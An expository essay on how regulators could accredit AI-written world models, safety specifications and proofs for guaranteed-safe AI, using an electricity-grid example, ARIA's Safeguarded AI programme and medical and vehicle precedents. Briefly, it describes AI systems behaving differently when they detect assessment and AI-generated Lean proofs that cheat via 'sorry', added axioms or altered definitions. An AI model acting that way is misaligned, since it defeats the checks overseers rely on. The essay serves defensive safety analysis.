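# Accrediting world models and safety specifications built by AI systems

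## How safety guarantees use world models, specifications and proofs

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals under which an advanced AI system may act only once a computer has checked a mathematical proof that its behaviour meets a written safety standard. The proof concerns a mathematical description of the world, since nobody can prove theorems about the world itself. Engineers already use this method on small, critical pieces of software, but it is expensive because specialists have had to write the description, the standard and the proof largely by hand. Researchers now expect AI systems to write all three.

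A regulator or grid operator who receives a world model, a specification and a proof must decide whether they are good enough for a particular use. This decision is called accreditation. The proof is easy to judge because a simple program can check it. It is harder to judge whether the world model describes the world accurately and whether the specification captures what people wanted, and harder still when no human wrote either one.

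### The three parts

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, produced by three components together. The world model describes mathematically how the relevant part of the world responds to the system's actions. The safety specification states formally, in the world model's terms, which outcomes are acceptable and with what probability. The verifier establishes that the system meets the specification relative to the model, ideally by producing a proof certificate that a simple program can check. The definition also requires the specification to encode society's criteria for risk, preferably after collective deliberation, and the model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification. Where the model cannot be exact, it should err towards allowing too many possibilities.

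Suppose the operator of a regional electricity grid wants software to take over dispatch, which means deciding every five minutes how much power each generator and battery should deliver. An AI system writes a model of the grid and a specification that the probability of a forced power cut must be at most one in a million per year. It then finds a proof that the dispatch controller meets this specification, and a proof checker, a small program that accepts or rejects such proofs, accepts it.

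Without a model of the grid, engineers could prove little that matters. They could still prove facts about the controller's outputs, for instance that it never orders a generator to exceed its rated capacity, but a proof about power cuts needs a description of how the grid responds to the controller's orders. The operator could not establish the one-in-a-million figure by trial either. Supporting it at 95% confidence would take about three million years of operation without a power cut, and the grid would have to stay the same throughout.

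In the notation of Dalrymple and colleagues, slightly simplified, the system is a policy π, a rule that turns the history of observations and actions into the next action, possibly with randomness. The world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ gives each pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or bounds that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range. For the grid, ψ(π, m) is the highest probability of a forced cut within a year that the model allows, and the permitted range is from 0 to 1 in a million.

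Because m returns a set of distributions rather than a single one, it can represent uncertainty that can't be given a defensible probability. The AI may have good enough statistics on how often a certain type of transformer fails to use an ordinary probability, but no defensible figure for how many households will charge their cars on the first cold evening after a tariff change. For the second kind of uncertainty, which economists call Knightian, the model can list the possibilities without weighting them, and the proof must then hold for every one. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this especially for human behaviour, since they doubt that anyone could build a model of people that was both readable and highly accurate. However, if the list includes every conceivable pattern of behaviour, no controller can be proved safe.

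### A guarantee relative to a model

The guarantee holds only relative to the world model and the specification. If the real grid does something the model leaves out, the power may fail even though the theorem is still true. If the specification counts only power cuts longer than an hour as failures, a controller that switches off whole districts for fifty minutes at a time can be provably safe.

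Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to quantify the first of these problems. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification over n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. The grid controller takes 105,120 steps a year. Even with a superb model, where ε is one in a billion, the chance of a model error during the year can be as high as about one in 9,500. Adding the proved risk of one in a million brings the risk the operator can promise to about one in 9,400 per year, roughly a hundred times worse than the figure in the specification. The true risk may well be lower, because a wrong prediction need not cause a power cut, but the operator cannot promise that without further evidence. To hold the contribution of model error to one in a million per year, ε would have to be about one in a hundred billion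 per step.

The value of ε has to come from evidence about the grid, not from a proof. Establishing that value is most of the difficulty for an accrediting authority.

One objection to the whole approach is that the world is too complicated for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens as the model becomes less reliable. That is correct, but a guarantee can weaken until it is useless. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably must be working in a predictable world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. That may be true, but it gives no reason to think that people could read such a model, and they concede that interpretability and accuracy may conflict.

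The remaining reply, which is more useful to an authority, is that every method of making AI safe rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least puts them in writing, where outsiders can dispute them. A regulator who thinks the model's failure rate for transformers is too low can point to that line and ask for evidence. This works less well for an assumption that nobody wrote down, such as that there will be no ice storms, because there is no line to dispute.

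### Where AI becomes the author

For each of the three parts, Dalrymple and colleagues rank the available approaches by how much safety each would bring if it succeeded. The levels that matter most for AI-written artefacts (an artefact being any of the things to be accepted: a world model, a specification or a proof) are these:

| Part | Level | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| World model | 1 | A black-box simulator, trained on data |
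| World model | 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test by asking whether it gives enough credence to particular human-made models |
| World model | 3 | Probabilistic causal models, possibly machine-generated, after a full audit by human domain experts |
| World model | 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of fundamental physics |
| Specification | 4 | Probabilistic logic at the top, with neural networks standing in for some human concepts |
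| Specification | 5 | Specifications that AI synthesises from parts, with a human audit of every part |
| Specification | 6 | Hand-written specifications of comprehensive safety properties |
| Verifier | 8 | A search for failures with a known limit on how much remains uncovered |
| Verifier | 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which includes formal proof |
| Verifier | 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

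AI authorship of world models is clearest at level 3, where machine learning may generate the model if human experts audit all of it. A language model can, for example, write a probabilistic program, which is ordinary code with explicit random choices. Dalrymple and colleagues place such a program at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it. The AI can therefore raise the program's level only by making it easier for people to check.

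For specifications, AI first plays a part at level 5, where it composes the specification and people audit the parts. Mistakes can still arise in how the parts are combined. "Customer" and "forced cut" may each have a sensible definition, while the sentence that combines them leaves out a hospital that buys its power through a private network. Dalrymple and colleagues rank a comprehensive hand-written specification one level higher, at 6, but writing one takes a great deal of work. They expect AI to help with checking too, by criticising proposed specifications or finding cases on which two candidates differ. They also warn that a measure which tracks harm well in ordinary conditions can stop tracking it once a capable system optimises against the measure, so a specification may need to be very accurate to be of any use. For example, training a dispatch controller hard to avoid "forced cuts"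 also rewards it for finding gaps in the definition.

AI does more of the authorship in one of the paper's examples, which replaces old software with a verified version. An AI system reads the legacy code and infers what its programmers intended it to do, and that inference serves as the world model. If the inference is mistaken, the new program will provably match the mistake instead of what the programmers intended.

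Dalrymple and colleagues hold that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, and that level 9 suffices for formal proofs. Level 10, which would let people read the proof for themselves, is unnecessary even when an untrusted AI wrote the proof. However long the proof is, people need to understand only the checker, which can be a few hundred lines of code. With a level 3 world model, experts have to read the whole model, because no small program can compare it with the grid.

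### The Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, has a programme to turn these ideas into working tools, with a budget of £59m according to the programme's current web page, *Safeguarded AI*. David Dalrymple, one of the 2024 framework's two lead authors, designed the programme. Its plans for AI authorship go back to Dalrymple's earlier sketch, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, published online under the name davidad. In that sketch, AI "modellers" would write descriptive models of real-world data, and AI "elicitors" would help people express what they wanted in the model's formal language. The human work would shrink to something like code review. Some modellers would look for errors by finding sequences of events that the model allowed but that people would find very surprising.

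The sketch included the objection that people judge formal statements badly, even ones only a few hundred lines long. In reply, davidad hoped that the right formal definitions would turn out to be short, and cited Google, where at least three people have reviewed each of several billion lines of code. AI assistants could also help, but reading their explanations would not replace understanding the formal text.

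*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the official plan, proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI-built safeguard that would let an autonomous system act only within agreed specifications. Frontier models, meaning the most capable general AI systems of the day, would build the world model and the specifications under the supervision of human domain experts. Other copies would search for proofs, and a training procedure would turn a powerful model into a controller that was easier to verify. Dalrymple called the world model the "root of trust" for certification, and teams of humans had to audit it because everything else would depend on it.

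The research programme's technical targets were looser than that demand. For world models, they ranged from level 2 to level 4 on the scale above, and level 2 involves testing a learned model without fully auditing it. For safety guarantees, they ranged from verifier level 7 to level 9, and level 7 is just below the point where Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees begin. A range was reasonable because the programme did not know what would prove feasible, but an authority could not treat everything within it as equally fit for accreditation.

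Balancing electricity grids was among the first demonstrations suggested. Dalrymple wanted applications where the science was settled and chaotic dynamics did not dominate, so that the main difficulty would be the number of components. A grid fits this description fairly well, which makes the invented example a favourable one. Whatever is hard to accredit there will presumably be harder in epidemiology or the economy.

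The 2024 plan also had the political aim of getting leading developers and states to agree to use frontier AI only within gatekeeper safeguards. In Dalrymple's game-theoretic model, they could rationally agree to this if the programme persuaded the world that gatekeepers were feasible in under fifteen years and would yield more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way.

Both the machine-learning plan and the political one later changed. In November 2025 ARIA dropped the programme's dedicated machine-learning strand, as it announced in an interview with Dalrymple, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Four or five frontier models in a row had exceeded Dalrymple's expectations, and most of the abilities the strand was supposed to develop now seemed likely to arrive without ARIA's help. ARIA put its effort into the mathematical tools instead. The cancelled strand would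 have given £18m to a non-profit body with strong governance and security standards, according to the programme's funding page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. That body would have fine-tuned a system to write world models, but the expected author is now whatever general-purpose model the AI companies offer. An accrediting authority will probably know much less about how such a model was developed.

Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, then succeeded Dalrymple as its director, and Dalrymple became technical adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann no longer counts on timely international agreement about gatekeepers and aims instead to make society more resilient. Most importantly for accreditation, Ammann writes that as proof search grows and AI makes proofs easier to produce, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions",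 which are what people most need to understand and audit. The programme is funding interfaces to help them do this. Ammann leaves open how much AI can help with this work, because that depends on how aligned and reliable the AI systems are.

The new applications are in cybersecurity. In its May 2026 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), ARIA asked for software components with machine-checked proofs of their key security properties. ARIA expects applicants to state the threat model, the assumptions and what must still be trusted, and requires them to publish all specifications and proofs. An independent team attacks each system in every eight-week cycle because, even if the proof is sound, a specification may be incomplete or an assumption may fail in deployment. Ammann made the same point that June in a letter to a technology society, SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them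 Gone*, and added that getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system, at scale, "remains genuinely hard".

By late 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22m and had abandoned a planned second call for applications in physical infrastructure. Existing infrastructure projects would run to their scheduled end. Grid balancing is still on the list of possible demonstrations, and AI authorship is still a goal. ARIA's *Funded projects* says the programme's theorists are designing languages in which teams of humans, "and, later, AI systems", can define world models, specifications and certificates.

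The turn to software only partly helps the grid operator. In its call, ARIA argues that attacks made purely by sending data to a machine have a bounded surface, which engineers can in principle describe in full. It excludes social engineering, misconfigured systems and physical side channels. Even within those limits, much of the modelling is still to be done, because manufacturers typically specify how a processor's instructions behave only in prose documents hundreds of pages long. A grid has no such boundary, because its model must describe weather, wear and customers' habits. The eight projects should produce good evidence on how far AI can scale up proof and some on how well teams write specifications. They will produce much less on whether an AI-written model of a physical system can be trusted.

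### The trusted base of the grid example

The trusted base of a guarantee is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but that the proof does not establish. For the grid, it includes at least the following.

- The world model has to fit the real grid or err towards caution. This goes for its figures on demand, wind, line capacity and equipment failure, and also for its structure. A model in which power stations fail independently of one another will miss the cold snap that freezes the gas supply to six of them at once.
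- The grid has to stay within the conditions that the proof assumes. Software can watch for departures and hand control to a simpler backup controller, as Dalrymple and colleagues advise. But if the guarantee relies on the monitor and the backup, any part of them that the proof does not cover joins the trusted base.
- The specification has to be faithful, meaning that it accepts and rejects the same behaviour as the people who asked for it would. They may or may not regard a rolling blackout, a drop in voltage or a two-second interruption as a forced cut. Somebody with the standing to do so must also have chosen one in a million as the acceptable risk.
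- The controller in the control room has to be the one in the proof. Ammann notes that a party who did not produce a proof needs good reason to think that it concerns this system and not some other. Compilers, processors and the rounding of numbers inside a neural network can all open a gap between the two.
- Meters, switches and communication links have to work as well as the model assumes. A controller that receives a false reading may respond to it perfectly.
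- The proof checker has to be sound, along with its axioms and the computer that runs it. The statement it checked must also be the statement that the operator thinks it checked.

These items differ greatly in size. Experts can read a small checker line by line and reuse it for every later proof. A model of a regional power grid might have tens of thousands of components, and it changes whenever someone builds a wind farm or installs rooftop solar panels.

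The AI that searched for the proof is not in the trusted base, because the checker rejects the certificate if the search goes wrong. The guarantee depends on what the model and the specification contain, not on who wrote them, so an authority that could check every line of them against the grid and the public's wishes would not need to trust the AI that wrote them. No authority can do that for a model of this size. Auditors accept whatever they leave unchecked because they trust the author, so in practice the trusted base includes that AI.

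## What accrediting an AI-built model would mean

Authorities accepted models they could not fully check long before AI systems wrote any. The US Department of Defense uses simulations to help decide whether to field new equipment, though it cannot fight a war in advance to check them. In its current instruction, DoD (2024) defines accreditation as the official certification that a model or simulation is "acceptable for use for a specific purpose". An accreditation authority, either an organisation or a single person, makes the decision using stated criteria, and the record must name that authority.

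A grid regulator could adopt this definition almost unchanged. To accredit the AI-written grid model, it would decide that the model is acceptable for proofs about a particular dispatch controller under particular conditions. This decision would not mean that the model is true. Every model leaves things out, and the regulator has to judge whether the omissions matter for this controller. The instruction has no special rule for AI-written models, so an AI-written simulation for the department would need the same accreditation as any other.

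### Accreditation and its neighbours

Verification and validation supply the evidence for accreditation. DoD defines verification as determining that a model accurately represents its developer's conceptual description and specifications, and validation as determining how accurately the model represents the real world from the perspective of its intended use. Engineers verify the grid model by confirming that its code calculates power flows as the design document requires, and they validate it by comparing the predicted flows with metered ones.

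Verifying that a model's code matches its design is less informative when a single AI system wrote both, because they may match perfectly and be wrong in the same way. When one engineer writes the design and another writes the code, a mismatch can expose a mistake by either.

Validation measures how accurate a model is, but somebody still has to decide whether it is accurate enough. DoD allows different people to make these two judgments. The director of the Defense Intelligence Agency makes the final decision on whether a simulation represents foreign forces accurately, but the part of the department that wants to use the simulation must still accredit it for that use. For a model of the grid, a weather service could judge how well it represents storms and the grid's owner could judge the lines and transformers, while the regulator decided whether the whole model was good enough. This would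 suit a model too large for any one body to assess, although somebody would also have to check how the parts fit together.

Accrediting a model also differs from two decisions with similar names, product certification and laboratory accreditation. Product certification confirms that a product meets published requirements, which are usually the same for every customer. A certifier can confirm that an electricity meter is accurate without knowing whose house it will go into, whereas accrediting a grid model requires knowing what the model is for. Laboratory accreditation means that an outside body has found a testing laboratory competent to carry out certain tests, not that it has approved any particular model the laboratory examines.

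DoD's definitions cover only models. An authority could accredit a safety specification in much the same way, except that validators would compare it with what people want instead of with metered flows, which is harder because no instrument records what people want.

### Why acceptance attaches to an intended use

Whether a model is accurate enough depends on what the operator does with its predictions. Suppose the grid model predicts the load on each line to within 5%. That is probably accurate enough for planners choosing sites for new batteries, but not for a controller that runs lines at 97% of their capacity, because the true load might then be 102%.

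For this reason DoD requires a detailed statement of the intended use, covering the class of problem, how the user will apply the model and what kind of output they will use. The record must also identify the model's version, the sources and dates of its data, and its assumptions and limitations. For the grid, the statement might allow version 3.2 of the model, with network data from 1 March, to be used for proofs about forced power cuts under five-minute dispatch, at temperatures between −10°C and 35°C. The accreditation would not apply at −15°C or to proofs about electricity prices.

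The amount of evidence should also depend on the use. DoD asks only for effort in balance with the importance, risk and impact of relying on the model. The US Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, is more explicit. It covers AI models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, and it asks applicants to combine two factors into a "model risk". Model influence is the weight of the model's evidence relative to everything else that bears on the decision, and decision consequence is the seriousness of deciding wrongly. The higher the model risk, the more evidence the applicant needs that the model is credible, meaning that its performance deserves trust in that context.

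The same two factors appear in ASME V&V 40, an engineering society's standard for computational models of medical devices, and in NASA-STD-7009, NASA's standard for models and simulations. None of the three gives a formula for working out from these factors how much evidence is enough, so the authority still has to judge that itself.

The grid operator could give its model very different degrees of influence. The model has little influence if an engineer uses it to choose a week for line repairs but also has last year's records and a colleague's calculation. It has more if it guides automatic dispatch while independent relays can disconnect an overloaded line, though a wrong prediction would not directly damage equipment. In a guaranteed safe design, the model has about as much influence as it can, because a proof relative to it is the main reason for letting the controller act. An error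 may also cause a regional blackout, so the operator needs the strongest evidence that any of these frameworks would require.

An applicant who can't supply that evidence may still succeed by asking for a use that relies less on the model. The authority can add a human decision, an independent safeguard or narrower conditions, and then accept a model it would have rejected as the sole basis for action.

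### A medicines regulator and an AI measurement tool

In February 2025 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) accepted an AI tool for measuring liver disease in clinical trials. EMA calls this decision a "qualification" and says it was its first for an AI-based method. The decision fits the definition of accreditation above because the agency accepted one tool for one stated purpose.

The disease is MASH, formerly called NASH, a severe form of fatty liver disease. Drug trials for it depend on pathologists, who look at biopsies and score fat, inflammation, swollen cells and scarring. Pathologists often disagree with one another and with their own earlier scores. PathAI, a company in Boston, built a tool called AIM-NASH that produces the four scores from a scanned slide. EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025)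 describes how 76 pathologists made 116,346 annotations of features on slides to train the first set of neural networks. PathAI then used scores from ten experts to train further networks to turn those features into grades.

EMA examined the training data and the design, but nobody can read a neural network's rule for scoring inflammation like a formula, so most of the evidence came from the tool's performance. In the main study, PathAI used 1,501 biopsies from three drug trials. Panels of two expert pathologists, with a third to break ties, set a reference score for each biopsy. Eight other pathologists scored the biopsies by hand, and six scored them with the tool's help.

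PathAI measured agreement with the reference by weighted kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. To pass, assisted pathologists had to agree with the reference at most 0.1 less than unassisted ones did, after allowing for statistical uncertainty. They passed on all four features:

| Feature | Pathologist alone | Pathologist with AIM-NASH | AIM-NASH alone |
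|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.674 | 0.677 | 0.675 |
| Inflammation | 0.297 | 0.419 | 0.416 |
| Swollen cells | 0.414 | 0.563 | 0.562 |
| Scarring | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.636 |

EMA could accept the tool despite its unimpressive agreement of 0.419 on inflammation because individual pathologists did worse, and the trials have to get scores from some source. The tool was also more consistent. When three sites scanned the same slides, it gave the same inflammation grade 85% of the time, whereas pairs of pathologists agreed only 45% of the time.

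The tool's coloured overlays show pathologists where each feature is, and the overlay for swollen cells missed the target PathAI had set. EMA wrote that the study had formally not succeeded, but accepted the overlays because they only guide a pathologist who also looks at the slide. The tool was 9.3 percentage points better than pathologists at recognising the middle stages of scarring but 8.6 points worse at excluding them, so a trial that used it would admit more patients at those stages. To see whether this mattered in practice, EMA looked at finished trials that PathAI had rescored with the tool. Some results became clearer and some effects shrank, but EMA saw no sign of systematic bias.

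The acceptance covers only phase 2 and phase 3 MASH trials in which one central pathologist accepts or rejects each score and one model of scanner is used. It applies only to the locked version of the tool. EMA supported in principle PathAI's procedure for classifying changes as major or minor, but any drug company that relies on the tool must still report every change, including minor ones, in its application. Major changes may require a new qualification. EMA also warned that a model's performance can decline as the data it is used on drift away from its training data, and that nobody yet has a satisfactory method for managing this.

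The pathologist is supposed to be the main safeguard. When the FDA (2025) qualified the same tool that December, it stressed that pathologists remain fully responsible for the final interpretation. But their review seems to change little, since assisted pathologists and the tool alone agree with the reference almost equally well. Under the workflow, a pathologist who differs from the tool by one point still accepts its score, and a slide goes to a second pathologist only if the difference is two points or more. Differences that large arose in fewer than 2% of cases on any feature. The review can catch spoiled slides and gross errors, but it does not provide an independent score. A grid regulator that made human approval a condition of accreditation would need to know how often approvers refused.

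AIM-NASH also had an easier task than a world model has. A trial compares treated patients with patients on a placebo, and the tool scores both groups, so its random errors will usually make a real difference harder to detect rather than create a false one. A dispatch controller acts on its model every five minutes with no comparison group. Training may also have steered the controller towards whatever the model wrongly treats as safe.

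### Simulation in the approval of driverless vehicles

Vehicle regulators face a problem closer to the grid operator's. A manufacturer cannot drive a new automated vehicle through every dangerous situation on real roads, so it tests many of them in a virtual toolchain, a set of linked programs that simulate the vehicle, its sensors and the traffic. The regulator must then decide how much to trust the results.

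*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of automated driving systems in the European Union and sets criteria for judging validation results from virtual toolchains. The UN regulation on driver assistance systems covers the same question in an annex, and the Commission's research centre, JRC, has published technical guidance on it. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles. Manufacturers must show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

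The authority that approves a vehicle under these rules accepts the simulator's results as part of the case for that vehicle, but does not accept the simulator for every purpose. Manufacturers must also supply results from test tracks and real roads, which show directly whether the simulator correctly predicts, for example, braking distance on a wet surface. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's account of the draft global rules, adds that authorities judge whether simulation evidence is suitable and may require demonstrations, audits or further tests.

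The approval also limits where and how the vehicle may operate. The European regulation ties each driving system to an "operational design domain", the conditions it was designed for, such as certain roads, weather and times of day. The 2022 version covered only vehicles in a predefined area, vehicles on a fixed route and automated parking. The UN rules require manufacturers to run an audited safety management system throughout the life of the driving system, and to keep monitoring and reporting the system's performance after it goes on sale. The authority can therefore discover that it relied on inaccurate simulator results, though perhaps only after an accident.

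Track tests can confirm a simulator only in situations that testers can stage. The European regulation also covers critical scenarios, including unexpected conditions of exceptionally low probability. Manufacturers need simulation most for these scenarios, but have the least real data to check it against. A grid model has the same weakness, because grid operators have thousands of records of ordinary winter evenings and few or none of a regional collapse.

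In both precedents, the regulators made their task easier by comparing the new system with human practice. EMA asked whether the tool was about as good as an individual pathologist. The European regulation defines unreasonable risk as a higher risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service, and the UN rules require performance at least as good as a competent human driver's. A grid regulator could likewise ask whether the AI-written model predicts at least as well as the models its engineers already use. This test is reasonable and probably feasible, but it would not support a claim that the annual probability of forced power cuts is one in a million unless the engineers' existing models already could.

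### Accepting the artefact, the process or the author

An authority could accredit an AI-built model in three ways, which need different evidence.

It could accredit the artefact, here one version of the grid model for one use. EMA did this with AIM-NASH. Everyone then knows exactly what the evidence is about, but the decision lapses when the artefact changes. PathAI submitted its evidence in June 2023, and EMA adopted its opinion 20 months later. If a grid gained a wind farm or a large battery every few months, its model would be out of date before a review that long ended.

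An authority could avoid this delay by accrediting the process that produces the models. It would examine the AI system's instructions, the data it receives, the tests each model must pass and the people who review it. It would then accept new models from the same process with little or no further review. The safety management systems in the UN vehicle rules are a step in this direction, although the authority still approves each type of vehicle. EMA's response to PathAI's change procedure suggests more caution, because EMA thought the procedure sound in principle but still wanted to see every change. To accredit a process, an authority would also need evidence about the models it might produce in future, which it could not get from one good model.

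The most ambitious option would be to accredit the AI system itself, so that engineers could rely on any model or specification it wrote within some field. Aviation and other industries have rules for qualifying software tools in roughly this sense, but they did not design them for AI systems that write models or specifications. AIM-NASH is itself an AI system, but it is a weak precedent because its task was far narrower. It grades fat and inflammation on four levels each, swollen cells on three and scarring on five, so it can give only 240 different results for a biopsy, and human experts can score the same biopsy for comparison. An AI that writes grid models produces a new and very large model each time, usually with no expert version to compare it with.

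These options can overlap. A regulator might accredit each model individually but ask for fewer tests if the process that built it has a good record. Similarly, DoD already advises assessors to consider a model's history of use and any past accreditations, but as a supplement to documented verification and validation, which remain the basis of the decision.

### The case against accreditation

There is a simple argument that no authority could properly accredit an AI-built world model or specification for a demanding use. It has four premises:

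1. Artefacts large enough to be useful exceed what humans can review.
2. AI reviewers share the author's errors.
3. No independent standard exists to test the artefact against.
4. Nobody can qualify the AI that wrote it.

An authority might accept an artefact because people have read it, because other AI systems have looked for faults and found none, because it has passed tests, or because its author is reliable. Each premise removes one of these reasons. If all four premises are true and there is no other kind of reason, an authority that accredited the artefact would be trusting it more than the evidence justifies.

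The claim about human review rests partly on the model's size. If a grid model has 50,000 components and an engineer spends ten minutes on each, reading it takes about 8,300 hours, or roughly five working years. A team of ten could finish in six months, which is expensive but possible. Interactions are harder to review, because 50,000 components form about 1.25 billion pairs. Most pairs will not matter, but the reviewers have to know which ones do, and a list of components would not show, for example, that six power stations depend on the same gas pipeline.

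Using AI systems as reviewers would solve the problem of size. But developers train these systems on much the same text by much the same methods, so a reviewer may accept the same mistaken assumptions as the system that built the model. A similar problem arose on a small scale among human reviewers using AIM-NASH. When several pathologists scored 79 slides with the tool's help, they agreed perfectly about inflammation, with a kappa of 1. Yet in the main study, assisted pathologists' agreement with the expert reference on inflammation was only 0.419. The pathologists agreed with one another because they had all started from the same machine's score. An authority that saw only that agreement would have been far too confident in the result.

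The lack of an independent standard is most serious for specifications. DoD validates a model against a "referent", a codified body of knowledge about the thing modelled. For a world model of a power grid, meter readings and fault records provide at least part of a referent, though it is weakest for the rare events that matter most to a one-in-a-million guarantee. For the specification, nobody has a complete record of what the public would count as an acceptable power cut. If a precise record existed, there would be little need for an AI to write the specification.

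Engineers usually qualify a tool for a narrow and stable function, and writing models of the world is neither. A general-purpose AI system can do well on a thousand modelling tasks and fail on the next for reasons its developer cannot explain. The developer may replace the system within months, which makes old evidence less relevant. The system may also behave differently than it would in ordinary work if it detects that it is being assessed.

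The argument succeeds only if all four premises hold for the use in question. They could hold for dispatch across a whole region but not for a single substation, whose model an engineer could read in a week. The premises can also be partly true. AI reviewers might share most but not all of an author's errors, and tests might cover ordinary conditions well but storms badly. Several incomplete checks could together justify a decision that none would justify alone, provided they did not all miss the same faults. Showing that one premise is false would not be enough to justify accreditation, because the evidence that became available might still be too weak for the harm at stake.

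Part of the same argument applies to human-written models. Probably no one person understands the whole of a large military simulation, and its rarest scenarios are just as hard to test. But an assessor can question the people who wrote it, and they have qualifications and careers at stake. A second team with a different background will also often make different mistakes. An AI-built model would need some substitute for these assurances, and it is not obvious that one exists.

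## Proofs found by AI

The case against accrediting world models and specifications mostly does not apply to proofs. The rules of logic are an independent standard for what counts as a proof, and a small program can check a proof against them. An authority can therefore let an AI system it does not trust search for the proof.

This works because finding a proof is much harder than checking one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while, but confirming that 83 × 97 works takes a few seconds. The result of the multiplication is the same whether a mathematician or a known liar supplied the numbers.

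### From claim to certificate to verdict

The AI starts with a claim in a formal language and a definition of every term in it. It then searches for a proof by any method, including guesswork and millions of failed attempts. The AI gives a checker a certificate, which either lists the steps of the argument or supplies an object from which the claim follows by routine calculation. The checker confirms that each step is an axiom, an assumption stated in the claim, or a consequence of earlier steps under a fixed rule. If the last step is the claim, the checker accepts the certificate. If the checker rejects it, the claim may still be true.

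Dalrymple's 2024 plan for the Safeguarded AI programme takes the idea from "certifying algorithms", which output enough extra information with each answer for a very simple program to confirm that the answer is correct.

For a control system, the certificate can be a single function. Take a toy version of the grid controller with two quantities. The first, x, is how far the grid's frequency is from its target, in hundredths of a hertz, and the second, y, is the imbalance between supply and demand, in suitable units. At each step they change as follows:

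x′ = ½x + y

y′ = ½y

The controller halves both quantities, but the imbalance also pushes the frequency further off. The operator wants to know that x always stays within 10 of zero if x starts within 6 of zero and y starts within 4. Simulating a million starting points would leave infinitely many untried.

A Lyapunov function, named after the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, settles the matter. It is a function V that is zero when the system is on target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. The obvious guess is V = x² + y², but it fails. From x = 6 and y = 4, the system moves to x = 7 and y = 2, and V rises from 52 to 53. A better choice is V = x² + 4y², which from the same start goes 100, 65, 34.25, 15.06. To show that it falls from every other start too, the AI supplies this identity:

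V(x, y) − V(x′, y′) = ¼x² + ½(x − y)² + 1½y²

The right-hand side is a sum of squares, so it is positive unless x and y are both zero. The checker only has to multiply out the brackets. V starts at no more than 6² + 4 × 4² = 100 and never rises. Since x² is never larger than V, x always stays between −10 and 10. The true maximum is 7, so the certificate's bound is loose, but it is correct however many wrong functions the AI tried first.

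The method also works when chance is involved. Suppose that V is never negative and that its expected value never rises from one step to the next, whichever of the model's probability distributions applies. Then the probability that V ever reaches a million times its starting value is at most one in a million. If V starts at 1 and is at least a million in every state that counts as a forced power cut, V certifies the operator's figure. Letting V depend on the date limits the claim to one year. Mathematicians call such functions supermartingales, and Dalrymple's plan includes a version of them among the certificates he hopes to support.

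When a real grid's controller contains a neural network, Ammann expects AI developers to train a second neural network to serve as V, since nobody would write it by hand. The checker has to prove limits on what both networks can output across whole regions of states. This takes more work than multiplying out brackets, but still far less than the search.

If the checker accepts the toy certificate, x stays within 10 in any system that obeys the two equations. The certificate does not prove that the real grid obeys them or that 10 is the right limit.

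### Gaps that a checker does not close

The best evidence on what can go wrong comes from Lean, a language in which people and AI systems write mathematical definitions, theorems and proofs. Lean's proof checker is called its kernel. *Validating a Lean Proof*, part of the official Lean Language Reference, advises users to check any unreviewed AI-generated proof as if its author were trying to cheat.

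The simplest problem is an unfinished step. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of an argument and continue. The editor can then show the two blue ticks that mark a proved theorem even though an earlier result it depends on is unfinished. An AI can also add axioms. If it could not prove that two power stations fail independently, it might declare this as an axiom. One command reveals both problems by listing every axiom behind a theorem, with "sorry" counted as one. According to the Lean Language Reference, only three standard axioms should appear. However, the list leaves out assumptions inside the claim itself, such as a definition of the grid that makes failures independent.

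Definitions can also change the meaning of a claim while its wording stays the same. To guard against this, the user can write the intended statement in a separate trusted file, and a tool called comparator confirms that the AI proved exactly that statement. Comparator also builds the AI's files in a sandbox, since Lean code can run arbitrary commands on the user's computer. It cannot help if the trusted file is wrong. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately misstated a famous conjecture about sums of two primes so that 3 + 3 counted as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. All six checkers accepted the proof.

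A theorem can also be true of the equations but not of the installed system. Suppose the grid's software can set the imbalance y only to whole numbers and rounds halves up. When y reaches 1, the controller halves it to 0.5 and the software rounds it back to 1. The imbalance never disappears and the frequency settles 2 units off target, even though the theorem correctly states that both shrink to zero under the equations. Real software has similar gaps between what is proved and what runs. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* describes two faults found by testing a formally verified file-compression program. One was a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses, and a 156-byte file was enough to trigger it. The other was in the program's own archive reader.

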